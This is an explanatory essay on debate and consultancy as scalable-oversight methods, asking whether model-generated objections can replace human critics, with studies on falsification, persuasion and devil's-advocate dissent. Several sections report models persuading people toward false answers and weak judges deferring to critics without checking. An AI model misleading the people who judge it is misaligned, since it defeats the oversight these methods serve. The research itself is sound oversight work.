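# Whether model-generated objections can stand in for human critics in debate

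## What does a critic do, and when has a model done it?

People test claims by exposing them to critics. Journals send papers to referees, and software companies have programmers review one another's code before release. A critic offers objections, which are reasons against a claim or the argument for it, and the people who have to decide whether to accept the claim see how well it stands up to them. Human critics don't have to believe their objections, and defence lawyers often don't. Since 2018, some AI safety researchers have proposed using language models, systems such as GPT-4 or Claude that read and write text, as critics. A model critic objects to claims made by a person or another model. How far its objections can replace a human critic's depends on which part of the critic's work they are meant to do.

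The proposals are part of scalable oversight, the search for ways for people or weaker models to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Developers train models on the judges' verdicts, so if judges reward code that merely looks right, training will produce more of it.

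Human critics could help such judges, but there are too few of them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, noted that human time is expensive and that an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to detect. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, added that people are slow compared with computers and that advanced systems may give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are hard to see. Expertise is the hardest shortage to fix, because no amount of money can hire a reviewer who knows more than a system that has surpassed everyone in its field. Model critics are therefore most attractive where good human critics are hardest to find, which is also where the quality of a model critic is hardest to check.

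### Three jobs and a sorting program

Suppose a model writes a short program and claims that it sorts every list of numbers into ascending order. One critic suggests running it on the list 3, 1, 3. The program returns 1, 3 instead of 1, 3, 3 because it drops repeated numbers. Another critic says only that experts doubt the program.

Anybody with a computer can check the failing list in seconds, without knowing anything about the critic. The listener can't run the report of expert doubt, and has to trust the critic that these experts exist, that they looked at this program and that their doubts are well founded. The report may be true, and careful people's doubts are some reason for concern, but the report doesn't identify anything a programmer could repair.

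A critic can help people decide about this program by finding a flaw in it and by changing what a listener believes about it. If the program holds up against the criticism, that can also give others a reason to accept it, including people who will never see the code.

Whether a critic has found a flaw depends only on the claim and the objection, not on the audience or its opinion of the critic. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely. A claim has a set of conditions H and a proposition P, and it is true when every input x that meets H also makes P true. A counterexample is an input x* that meets H but makes P false. For the sorting program, H requires x to be a list of numbers, and P holds if the output contains the same numbers in ascending order. The list 3, 1, 3 meets H but makes P false, so the claim is false.

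To stand in for people at this job, a model would have to find the flaws that people find. Sinha and colleagues collected 324 faulty programs from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and asked models for inputs that would expose each fault. The best models of early 2025 found one for fewer than 9% of the programs, although the rating of one model, OpenAI's o3-mini, implied that it could solve nearly half of the underlying problems itself. Those models are long out of date. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports newer tests on code and logic puzzles, in which models that solved 60–74% of the problems correctly judged 76–91% of proposed solutions. Judging a solution is easier than producing a failing input, and a checker that approved everything would score about the same as the solve rate, so only the margin above that rate reflects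 skill at spotting errors. The models did exceed it, and in some of the debates on code the critic supplied an input on which the answer failed, as the first critic of the sorting program did.

A critic can also change what a listener believes, and models can plainly do this. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while a chat partner pushed them toward one of two answers. They chose that answer 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a person with a financial incentive to succeed. But to stand in for a human critic, a model has to change beliefs as a human critic would and also change them in the right direction. These demands can conflict, because human critics sometimes talk people out of the truth, and a model that reproduced their effect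 would do so too.

A critic's remaining job is to give reason to accept the claims that survive its objections. Surviving a model's objections can support a claim as strongly as surviving a person's only if the model's objections had a real chance of defeating the claim if it were false. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) set out this condition in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, where a passed check counts as evidence only if it had a known chance of exposing an error, however the model answers. In their example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule that has to meet J requirements. If the organiser checks one requirement at random, a schedule that violates any of them fails with probability at least 1/J. Questions that only ask for clarification may guide later checks, but they don't count as evidence.

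The sorting program works the same way. If it fails on a share p of the lists a tester might draw, k independent draws all miss the fault with probability (1 − p)^k. With a fault on one list in a hundred, a hundred tests miss it 37% of the time and three hundred miss it about 5% of the time. A program that fails only when the list contains one particular large number would pass all three hundred almost every time, so passing would show very little. Sinha and colleagues had to remove 21 contest entries in which somebody had planted such a failure on a single unlikely constant, perhaps as bait for rivals who earn points by breaking other people's code. They also ran random tests, for up to a minute each, against 403 faulty programs. The tests came from a model that had read the problem but not the faulty program, and 345 of the programs survived.

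The worth of a pass depends on the critic's catch rate and false-alarm rate. The catch rate is the probability that the critic raises an objection the judge upholds when the answer is wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the same probability when the answer is right. There is little evidence yet that model critics do this job reliably. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations, with no human participants, in which one model challenged another's answers to difficult science and exam questions. For some pairs of models but not others, the answers that the challenger accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest.

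### One job without the others

A critic can correctly identify a flaw without persuading the listener. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report a conversation in which a model correctly explained why a participant's answer was wrong, but the participant kept it.

Elasky and colleagues found a related pattern in model judges. In transcripts where the judge reached a correct verdict, they counted how often it had worked through the problem itself. For one judge, gpt-oss-20B, the figure was 67–82% when no critic spoke and 16–31% when one did. They write that the judge treated the critic's speech as "testimony to summarize" rather than a claim to verify. The judge lost little by this because the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a better critic, the same habit would do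 more harm. A judge who receives the list 3, 1, 3 and never runs the program is taking a checkable objection on trust.

A critic can also change beliefs without finding a flaw. The report of expert doubt might persuade a whole room to abandon a program that works perfectly. A critic can even give good grounds for acceptance without finding a flaw or changing anyone's mind. If the program is correct and its users already trust it, thorough testing changes neither the code nor their opinion, but it gives them a reason for an opinion that was previously a guess. And even after a critic catches the fault in handling repeated numbers and the programmer fixes it, we know little about how many other faults the same critic would miss.

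### Debate and consultancy

In proposals for AI oversight, the critic argues before a judge, a person or model that hears the arguments and then decides whether an answer is right. The best-known arrangement is debate. In Irving and colleagues' version, two models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards one model at the other's expense, so a debater gains by exposing flaws in its opponent's case, and Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If the question is whether the program sorts every list, one model might answer yes and the other no. The second model offers the list 3, 1, 3 as a counterexample, the first has to explain why a 3 is missing from the output, and the judge can run the program to check.

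Irving and Askell planned experiments with people as both debaters and the judge, because the models of 2019 could not sustain a debate in ordinary language. They required that the judge be able to check at least some facts, since it would be useless to debate the result of a coin flip that only the debaters had seen.

Measuring what an opponent contributes to debate requires a version without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose. A single expert argues for one answer, which is right half the time, and the judge asks questions, but no critic replies. The consultant may write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge gets the same amount of argument either way. All the judges were people. The debaters and consultants were people in some sessions and GPT-4 in others, and only the GPT-4 sessions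 bear directly on model critics. Zhang and colleagues observe that everyday chatbot use already has the structure of consultancy, with one person, one model and no critic.

Elasky and colleagues put models in every role, with a weaker model as judge. They used proposer-critic debate, in which one model gives an answer and a second agrees or disagrees with it and argues its case. Their consultancy also differs from the original because the consultant defends its own answer, whereas the consultant of Michael and colleagues had to defend a false answer in half the sessions. Beating a consultant who must mislead the judge half the time is easier than beating one that argues for its own best answer, so comparisons of debate with "consultancy" do not all measure the same advantage.

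### Belief shift and accuracy gain

Experiments on critics measure two quantities that are easy to confuse. Belief shift is how far people's stated beliefs or confidence move, in either direction. Accuracy gain is how much more often their judgments are correct after the objection than before it.

Suppose ten judges assess a sorting program that works. Six believe that it works and four believe that it is faulty. A critic then says that experts doubt the program. Three of the six lose faith in it, and one of the four decides that it works because the objection is so weak. The number of correct judges has fallen from six to four, though the critic might seem effective because four of the ten changed their minds. If three of the changes had been corrections and one a new error, the number of correct judges would have risen to eight, with the same share of judges changing their minds. Accuracy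 gain is the number of corrections minus the number of new errors, divided by the number of judges, so it can't be calculated from the number of changed minds alone.

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 123 students discussed reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the experimenters assigned it. On the last question, it always argued against the student's own answer, which was right about half the time. The model persuaded the student in 79% of cases. Average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The model succeeded in 82% of the cases where it argued for a false answer and 76% of those where it argued for the true one, so most students who had been right became wrong, and most who had been wrong became right. The experimenters had picked questions on which each student felt least sure, and the 79% would presumably have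 been lower for firmer beliefs.

Liu and colleagues measured the effects of arguing for correct and incorrect answers separately. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher when Claude argued for the correct answer and 15.1 points lower when it argued for the wrong one. For human persuaders, the effect was 7.8 points in either direction. An experiment that tested only one direction would have shown either a large benefit or a large harm from the same ability to persuade. With an even mixture of the two, Claude would have lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points compared with working alone, and human persuaders would have had no net effect.

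A study of critics therefore needs to record each judge's answer before and after the arguments, and to include judges who start out wrong as well as judges who start out right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did both in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, with people as judges in some experiments and weaker models in others. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic and half with a true one, so the experiments could show both corrections and new errors. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The judges who saw debates started ten points lower and had more room to improve, which may explain some of the difference between the two changes.

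## Does imagining a critic change what people believe?

People can think of objections to their own beliefs without help. Psychologists had experimented with such imagined critics for decades before anyone proposed using a model as the critic. Their results show how much a critic can achieve without adding new information. Some of the failures they found occur because the critic is imagined, while others could affect any critic, including a model.

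### Considering the opposite

Most people examine evidence more harshly when it contradicts their beliefs. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments against their beliefs, worked harder to refute them and judged them weaker than arguments that supported their beliefs.

*How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes an experiment in which strong supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies that seemed to show that it did or did not deter murder. In an earlier version, people on both sides became more extreme, even after reading studies that contradicted them. A later version, from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), tried to correct this bias with instructions. The experimenters told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or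 juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study just as highly if it had come out the other way.

Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads that murders fell in the states that introduced it. If murders had risen, she would probably have objected that those states differed from the rest in other ways. The second instruction prompts her to notice that the same objection applies to the result she likes.

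Participants who received the appeal to fairness were as biased as those in the earlier experiment. Participants who considered the opposite did not rate the studies on their own side more highly, and their views did not become more extreme. The instruction to consider the opposite therefore prevented a belief shift instead of producing one. Nobody could score the participants' views as right or wrong, so the experiment does not show whether the instruction made those views more accurate.

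A parallel experiment concerned how people test their first impressions of someone's personality. Across the two experiments, which had 150 participants in total, Lord and colleagues prompted people to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to see. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than an appeal to fairness did. People may not need to think of the opposing case themselves if it is presented to them.

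The technique may also work for less flattering reasons. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a 2024 review, suggests that people who consider two possibilities may simply choose a point between them, or may feel less certain and move to a more moderate view. Someone who does either will moderate a true belief as readily as a false one, without having found a flaw in it.

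The effect is also inconsistent. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), people rated a supplier after seeing a high figure that tended to pull their ratings up. Considering the opposite lowered their average cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75 and their stated chance of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%, but it made no detectable difference to their rating of the supplier's service. The two reductions were statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for change in a single direction.

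### Writing the argument as a dialogue

An imagined critic can also argue a whole case. In *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity*, Zavala and Kuhn (2017) gave 60 undergraduates the platforms of two invented candidates for mayor of a troubled city. One candidate's promises included lower rents and a curfew for teenagers, while the other's included more housing and a new stadium. Half the students wrote a debate between two evenly matched television commentators who supported different candidates, and the other half wrote an essay on the merits of both candidates. Every student then wrote a script for a two-minute television appearance supporting their preferred candidate.

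In the dialogue group, 25 of the 30 students made at least one comparison of the candidates that drew on several issues, compared with 9 of the 30 essay writers. Both groups also wrote television scripts under the same instructions. The dialogue group's scripts mentioned more of the city's problems, 2.07 on average versus 1.23, and were more likely to criticise a candidate's plans. Only 20% of the dialogue group made an unsupported claim, compared with 60% of the essay writers.

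Afterwards, the students explained why two historians had given conflicting accounts of the same fictional war. Eight of the essay writers mostly treated knowledge as a set of certain facts, and none of the dialogue writers did. Zavala and Kuhn hadn't tested the students' ideas about knowledge beforehand, so they couldn't be certain that the dialogue had changed them.

These results concern the quality of reasoning. The experiment could not measure whether the students changed their minds, because nobody recorded which candidate they favoured at the start. There was also no correct choice of candidate. The scripts argued for one side, and their extra criticism may mean only that writing a dialogue had given the students better material for attacking the other. Zavala and Kuhn add that the students may have found the dialogue more novel and engaging than the essay. They describe imagined dialogue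 as a less desirable but still productive substitute for real discussion.

### The inner crowd

Questions with numerical answers make accuracy easy to measure. When many people guess a quantity, the average is usually closer to the truth than most individual guesses, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. One person can do the same by guessing twice and averaging the results, which psychologists call the wisdom of the inner crowd. But people's second guesses tend to be close to their first, and imagining a critic might help them make a second guess that differs more.

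Suppose the truth is 50 and somebody guesses 60. They then consider the question from another viewpoint and guess 44. The average is 52, which is off by 2, while the guesses were off by 10 and 6. Averaging works well here because the guesses bracket the truth, meaning they fall on opposite sides of it. But suppose the question is easy and the first guess is 52. If they then guess 30 from the other viewpoint, the average is 41, and the error grows from 2 to 9.

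In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig worked out how wrong a person's second guess can be before averaging it with the first does harm. Let e be the size of the first guess's error, and let d be the second guess's error, positive if it lies on the same side of the truth as the first and negative otherwise. The average misses by |e + d|/2, which is less than e whenever d lies between −3e and e. Averaging therefore helps if the second guess is closer to the truth than the first, or if it lies on the other side of the truth with less than three times the first guess's error.

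If the true answer is 50 and the first guess is 60, averaging in any second guess between 20 and 60 brings the estimate closer to the truth. If the first guess is 52, the second guess has to fall between 44 and 52 to help. The second guess of 30 that made the estimate worse on the easy question would have improved it on the hard one, where 60 and 30 average to 45.

Herzog and Hertwig asked students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Fifty then had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and guess again. Another 51 simply made a second guess. Herzog and Hertwig also averaged the first guess of each student in the first group with that of another student picked at random.

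| First guess averaged with | How often the two guesses bracketed the truth | Reduction in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A plain second guess | 7.9% | 0.3 |
| A guess made after looking for objections | 13.6% | 4.1 |
| Another student's first guess | 17.6% | 7.1 |

Looking for objections to one's own guess improved accuracy a little more than half as much as asking somebody else, although the difference was just small enough to be due to chance. For about a quarter of the students who looked for objections, averaging their guesses made them less accurate.

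The students' objections did not reliably lead them to better answers. They typically missed the dates by more than 120 years, and their second guesses were only about 4.5 years closer to the truth than their first, an improvement that could have been due to chance. Only the average of the two guesses was reliably more accurate than the first, and the experimenters did the averaging. Herzog and Hertwig do not claim that people average their own guesses spontaneously.

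Later work has made the gain look less certain. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, report that White and Antonakis reanalysed the data with four other measures of accuracy and reached different conclusions about the technique. The two teams may have disagreed because Herzog and Hertwig's averages left out the highest and lowest fifth of participants. The students told to look for objections could also see their first guesses, while the others could not, so the instruction was not the only difference between the groups. Gomilsek and colleagues do not consider this a flaw, because each arrangement may have helped the group that had it.

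An experiment to separate the two factors asked 285 people to estimate quantities such as the lifespans and brain weights of animals. In every condition, the average of two guesses beat the first guess between 52% and 54% of the time. By this measure, people who considered the opposite did not do detectably better than people who just guessed again. Another person's guess still helped more than a second guess of one's own.

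### The friend who disagrees

*Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* (Van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2022) tested a different way of prompting the second guess, asking people to answer again as someone they often disagreed with. In five experiments, in which 6,425 adults made 53,086 estimates, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate with this prompt than when people were simply asked to guess again. Whether the prompt helped at all was later disputed.

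*Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*, in Behavioral Scientist, reports that answering as a friend who usually agrees brought no such benefit, so imagining another person was not enough. It also reports that answering as a disagreeing friend made people's averages worse when they estimated what percentage of American adults owned a cell phone. The correct answer was 95%, and when the truth is near the end of the scale, a very different second guess is unlikely to be right.

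Fiechter (2024), in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the general benefit was an illusion. There were thousands of participants, but each experiment had only 6 to 12 questions. The original analysis allowed difficulty, but not the effect of disagreement, to vary between questions.

Suppose that imagining a disagreeing friend helps a great deal on three questions out of ten and hurts slightly on the other seven. With enough participants, researchers can measure the average effect on these ten questions very precisely. But they will have learned little about the next ten, which might include only one where it helps. An analysis that assumes the same effect for every question will therefore greatly overstate how certain the benefit is to carry over to new ones. When Fiechter let the effect vary across questions, he no longer found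 an overall gain.

Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, replied with three new experiments and 2,884 participants. The first two used 120 questions with percentage answers, such as China's share of the world's tea production. They gave each participant ten of these, so they could test far more questions without exhausting participants.

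People's second guesses followed their first much less closely when they answered as the imagined friend. The correlation between the two guesses was about 0.75 when people answered both times as themselves and 0.33 when they made the second guess as the friend. Taking the friend's view also made the two guesses more likely to fall on either side of the correct answer. This happened in 36% of cases in the first experiment and 42% in the second, compared with 21% and 18% when people answered both times as themselves. However, the overall gain in accuracy was not clearly distinguishable from zero in the first experiment, and only just so in the second.

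Van de Calseyde and Efendić then ranked the questions by how far off people's first guesses had been. Averaging the two guesses helped more on harder questions under every instruction, but the benefit rose about three times as steeply when people made the second guess as the imagined friend. They concluded that taking a disagreeing perspective helps on difficult questions and harms on easy ones.

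This pattern follows from Herzog and Hertwig's arithmetic. The closer a first guess is to the truth, the smaller the range in which a second guess can help. Imagining the friend pushes people away from their first guess whether it was far off or nearly right. Fiechter was right that the original experiments did not establish a general benefit, but the narrower claim in the reply has better support.

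The narrower claim is harder to use, because people would have to know which questions are difficult. The researchers mainly measured difficulty by the error in people's first guesses, which nobody can calculate without the answer. They found much the same pattern when they measured it by how much first guesses varied from person to person. That measure doesn't require the answer, but it requires guesses from many people, and anyone who has those could average them instead of imagining a friend.

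### Lenient, exhausted and defensive critics

All these techniques rely on people finding good objections to their own views, and people tend to be lenient with their own arguments. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Neuroskeptic, 2015) describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues had volunteers solve logic puzzles and explain their answers. The volunteers later assessed answers and explanations presented as other people's, though one set was their own. Those who did not notice the trick rejected their own argument almost 60% of the time. They were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong, so they could tell good arguments from bad ones but had not examined their own closely enough.

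About half the volunteers did notice, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. These volunteers tended to do well on the puzzles, so the 60% figure comes from people who may have been paying less attention from the start. More careful reasoners might be less lenient with themselves.

Trying harder to think of objections can also backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to list either two or ten ways in which an event might have turned out differently. Those asked for ten were more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable. Ten alternatives are hard to think of, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few real alternatives. Someone who sets out to find ten flaws in a claim and finds four may therefore end up more confident in it than someone who stops after two.

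Weak objections can protect the belief they attack. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could be inoculated against persuasion, much as they are against disease. He gave people mild objections to beliefs they had rarely heard questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, along with replies. They then resisted a stronger attack better than people who had not been prepared this way. People who imagine a critic choose the objections themselves, and can easily choose ones they already know how to answer. If their belief is false, answering those objections may only make it harder for a real critic to correct.

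People can also imagine an audience they will have to justify themselves to. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked people for their thoughts on controversial issues and told some they would have to explain their views to someone else. Participants who had not yet committed to a position and did not know the other person's views became more self-critical and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already stated a position put more of their effort into defending it. Participants who knew the other person's politics tended to shift their stated views toward that person's, a change in belief with no particular connection to the truth.

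Having to justify a choice to an audience may not improve it, even if the audience is introduced at the right time. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* cites a warning from Larrick, who studies ways of correcting bias, that asking people to justify their choices helps only if they know a better way of choosing. For example, someone who has never heard of averaging guesses is unlikely to discover it by preparing to defend a guess.

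Timing is also a problem for the inner-crowd experiments, since participants always gave their first guess before they looked for another viewpoint. They had little reason to defend a guess about tea production. People who have publicly argued for a policy or approved a product have more at stake, and if they imagine a critic only afterwards, they may already be justifying what they have done.

### What an outside critic could change

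Several of these limits arise because the critic is imagined. Such a critic knows only what the believer knows. Herzog and Hertwig expected another person's guess to help more because two people rarely have the same knowledge and so tend to make different errors. An outside critic can supply a fact that the believer has never heard, whether that critic is a model or a colleague who role-plays the opposition without believing in it.

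But an outside critic helps only if its errors differ from those of the person it is criticising. In *Two to Tango*, Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011) asked competitive ballroom dancers who were long-time partners to estimate their own performance scores. Both partners tended to overestimate, and sharing their estimates did not make them more accurate. Similarly, a model that had the same misconception as the person it was criticising would not help correct it.

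People also judge an argument more leniently when they think it is their own. Trouche and colleagues' volunteers became critical of their own arguments once they believed that somebody else had written them, and an outside critic knows from the start that the argument is somebody else's. But people who hear the critic's objection can examine it just as severely, since it isn't theirs either, and Edwards and Smith's results suggest that they will be especially severe when it contradicts their beliefs.

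People don't have to struggle to think of objections when someone else supplies them. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, compared coming up with objections to being given them. Participants learned that a study they had read about was invented. The experimenters then asked some of them to write at least three arguments for the opposite conclusion, with one example provided, and gave others three such arguments to think about.

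According to *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024), supplying people with arguments weakened the discredited belief more than an older technique in which people explain each possible conclusion themselves. This is some evidence in favour of outside objections, but the comparison is imperfect because people use the older technique before they read the false information and receive the supplied arguments afterwards.

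Other limits would remain with any critic. McGuire's mild objections came from an experimenter, and weak objections from a model could protect a false belief in the same way. People who have committed themselves publicly have a reason to be defensive whether they think of the objection themselves or hear it from a colleague or a machine. Averaging also works the same way for any second guess, so an outside critic who pulls people far from a nearly correct answer will make them less accurate.

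An outside critic also meets resistance that an imagined one largely avoids. Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner (2024) note that emotional commitment and group loyalty make people resist contrary ideas from others, and can leave them more certain than before. Even without such loyalties, people give other people's opinions too little weight. In Minson and colleagues' first experiment, 66 business students worked in pairs on questions such as how much an average Israeli family spends on food each month. After seeing their partner's estimate, they moved on average only 30% of the way toward it. They were also more likely to favour their own estimate when the two disagreed most, which is when the truth is most likely to lie between the two estimates. People may treat a model differently. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people’s inaccurate predictions* starts from the observation that people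 often avoid disagreement with other humans because it is socially and emotionally difficult.

Minson and colleagues also compared two ways of reaching a joint answer. Some pairs discussed their reasons, while others exchanged written numbers until they agreed. When the partners had started on opposite sides of the truth, both methods tended to reduce their error further. When they had started on the same side, only discussion did. Averaging doesn't help such a pair, because the partners need to work out which of them is closer, and they can't do that from the numbers alone. A critic that gave reasons could have helped these pairs choose, whereas they would have had to guess whether to trust a critic that only offered another number.

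## Does an objection lose force when nobody holds it?

An outside critic may not believe the objections it raises. When instructed to, a language model will argue against a correct answer as readily as against a wrong one. Psychologists distinguish authentic dissent, which comes from someone who holds the opposing view, from that of a devil's advocate, who argues against a view on assignment. If people respond properly only to authentic dissent, a model critic is at a disadvantage that better arguments may not remove.

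### Mill's argument

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) that people who know only their own side of a question have no good grounds for taking it. Their reasons may be sound, but they can't tell whether those reasons outweigh opposing ones they don't know. He also thought people had to hear objections "from persons who actually believe them" and who defend them as hard as they can, not just from teachers who share their own view and supply a refutation with each objection.

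The first claim in this argument is that people who believe an objection state it better. Mill wanted people to meet objections in their most plausible and persuasive form, and a teacher who thinks an objection is mistaken may not put it that way. The second claim is that believers keep pressing an objection after someone has answered it. Mill asked how anybody could know that an answer was satisfactory if the objectors had no chance to show that it wasn't.

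The other claim is that a critic's sincerity itself makes people take an objection seriously. Mill thought people had to feel the full force of a difficulty to understand the truth that resolves it. He described how religious creeds decay once nobody attacks them. Teachers and learners "go to sleep at their post", and followers end up repeating the words without much sense of what they mean.

Suppose a town council is about to approve a bridge. An engineer who thinks the design is unsafe writes down her objections but falls ill, so a colleague who thinks the bridge is fine reads them to the council word for word. If believers matter only because they state the case better, the reading should work as well as a speech by the engineer, at least until the council asks a question. If sincerity matters in itself, the council will give the objections less thought because it knows the colleague doesn't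 believe them.

Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument is on one side, so a student can understand a proof without meeting anyone who denies it. The list that exposes the faulty sorting program is a similar case. Mill also accepted substitutes for believers. If an important truth has no opponents, he wrote, people must imagine some and give them the strongest arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could invent. He admired Socratic dialogue, and to a lesser extent the formal disputations of medieval schools, for making students feel the difficulties of a question as if a committed opponent were pressing them. So even Mill might have accepted a critic without beliefs, provided that it argued well and the listener felt the force of its objections.

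### Authentic dissent and the devil's advocate

In two experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a devil's advocate creates that pressure. In one, people who faced authentic dissent had more original thoughts, considered the opposite position more and changed their attitudes more than people who faced a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, according to *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001). McGuire's mild objections had a similar effect, leaving people better able to resist a stronger attack.

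The participants in that experiment didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, and some may have assumed that the advocate agreed with them. Nemeth and colleagues therefore compared an authentic dissenter with three devil's advocates: one who participants knew believed the assigned position, one who they knew did not, and one whose opinion they didn't know. This time the researchers measured the solutions participants came up with, and those who heard the authentic dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who heard any of the advocates.

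The authentic dissenter had more effect than even the advocate who believed the assigned position, which is a problem for the claim that sincerity gives an objection its force. Listeners knew that this advocate believed the objection, and the advocate should have been able to argue for it as well as any other believer. But the advocate, unlike the dissenter, had not chosen to object. Listeners may have treated the speech as part of a procedure that would end when the advocate stopped talking, whereas someone who objects unprompted will probably still disagree afterwards.

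*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) made a similar comparison with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially favoured the same option, and in others they disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, and the groups' confidence in their choice helped explain the result.

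This supports Nemeth and colleagues' finding in a different population and on a different measure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sincerity. A split group has at least one member who wants evidence for another option, so its search for information would be more balanced even if the disagreement didn't change how the majority thought.

Real disagreement can also help when the dissenters are wrong. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) studied problems in which a group can find the best option only if its members pool what they know. Suppose three managers are choosing a supplier. All of them know the same two strengths of supplier B, and each knows a different strength of supplier A. Each manager alone knows more strengths of B, but together they know three of A and only two of B.

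Groups that started in agreement hardly ever solved such problems. Groups that disagreed solved them more often, even when nobody initially favoured the right option. In the example, a manager who mistakenly preferred supplier C could still have prompted the others to mention what they knew about A. Disagreement helped mainly by making the discussion more intense, and to some extent by making it less one-sided. Groups did better still when one member had favoured the right option from the beginning, so the content of the dissent mattered too.

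### Changing the speaker and keeping the words

It is hard to get two people to argue identically, so experiments with human critics tend to change the arguments along with the speaker. With a model, researchers can keep the instructions for producing the arguments the same and change only who people think is making them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) did this with 955 people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a follow-up to an experiment in which a model had talked people out of conspiracy theories. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that experts reject, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert.

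Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs. Neither the label nor instructing the model to write more like a person made a detectable difference.

The label "expert" did not explicitly mean a human. When Boissin and colleagues examined comments from participants given this label, 45% had clearly taken their partner for a person and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest had written too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out when they thought they were talking to an expert (47.5% compared with 42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief. The label also suggested expertise as well as humanity. If people trust experts more and machines less than they trust an ordinary stranger, the experiment can't show how well an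 ordinary stranger would have done.

For Mill's argument, the more important limitation is that both speakers appeared to mean what they said. The model was instructed to argue against whatever belief the participant named, as a devil's advocate would, but neither label suggested this. The experiment shows that an objection can change people's beliefs without a human who holds it, though it didn't test what happens when people know that the speaker would have argued against them whatever they believed. In an interview for *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin said that the source of an argument might still matter in other settings, and that her team planned to test an AI presented as adversarial or untrustworthy.

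Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that written messages about public policy were also equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. In the experiment, the messages moved the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 percentage points on average, and most participants believed the label.

A later experiment on conversations found the opposite. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with them about a pandemic conspiracy theory. The final sample of 554 included a control group that discussed something else. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who thought they were talking to an AI and by nearly twice as much among those who thought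 they were talking to a person. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would work better, because people might feel less judged by a machine. Instead, participants found the supposed human less threatening and more neutral, and this perceived neutrality helped explain the difference in persuasion.

Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those who remained may have been easier to fool and easier to persuade, which would exaggerate the advantage of the human label. The topic may also matter, since people seem to trust AI less about health.

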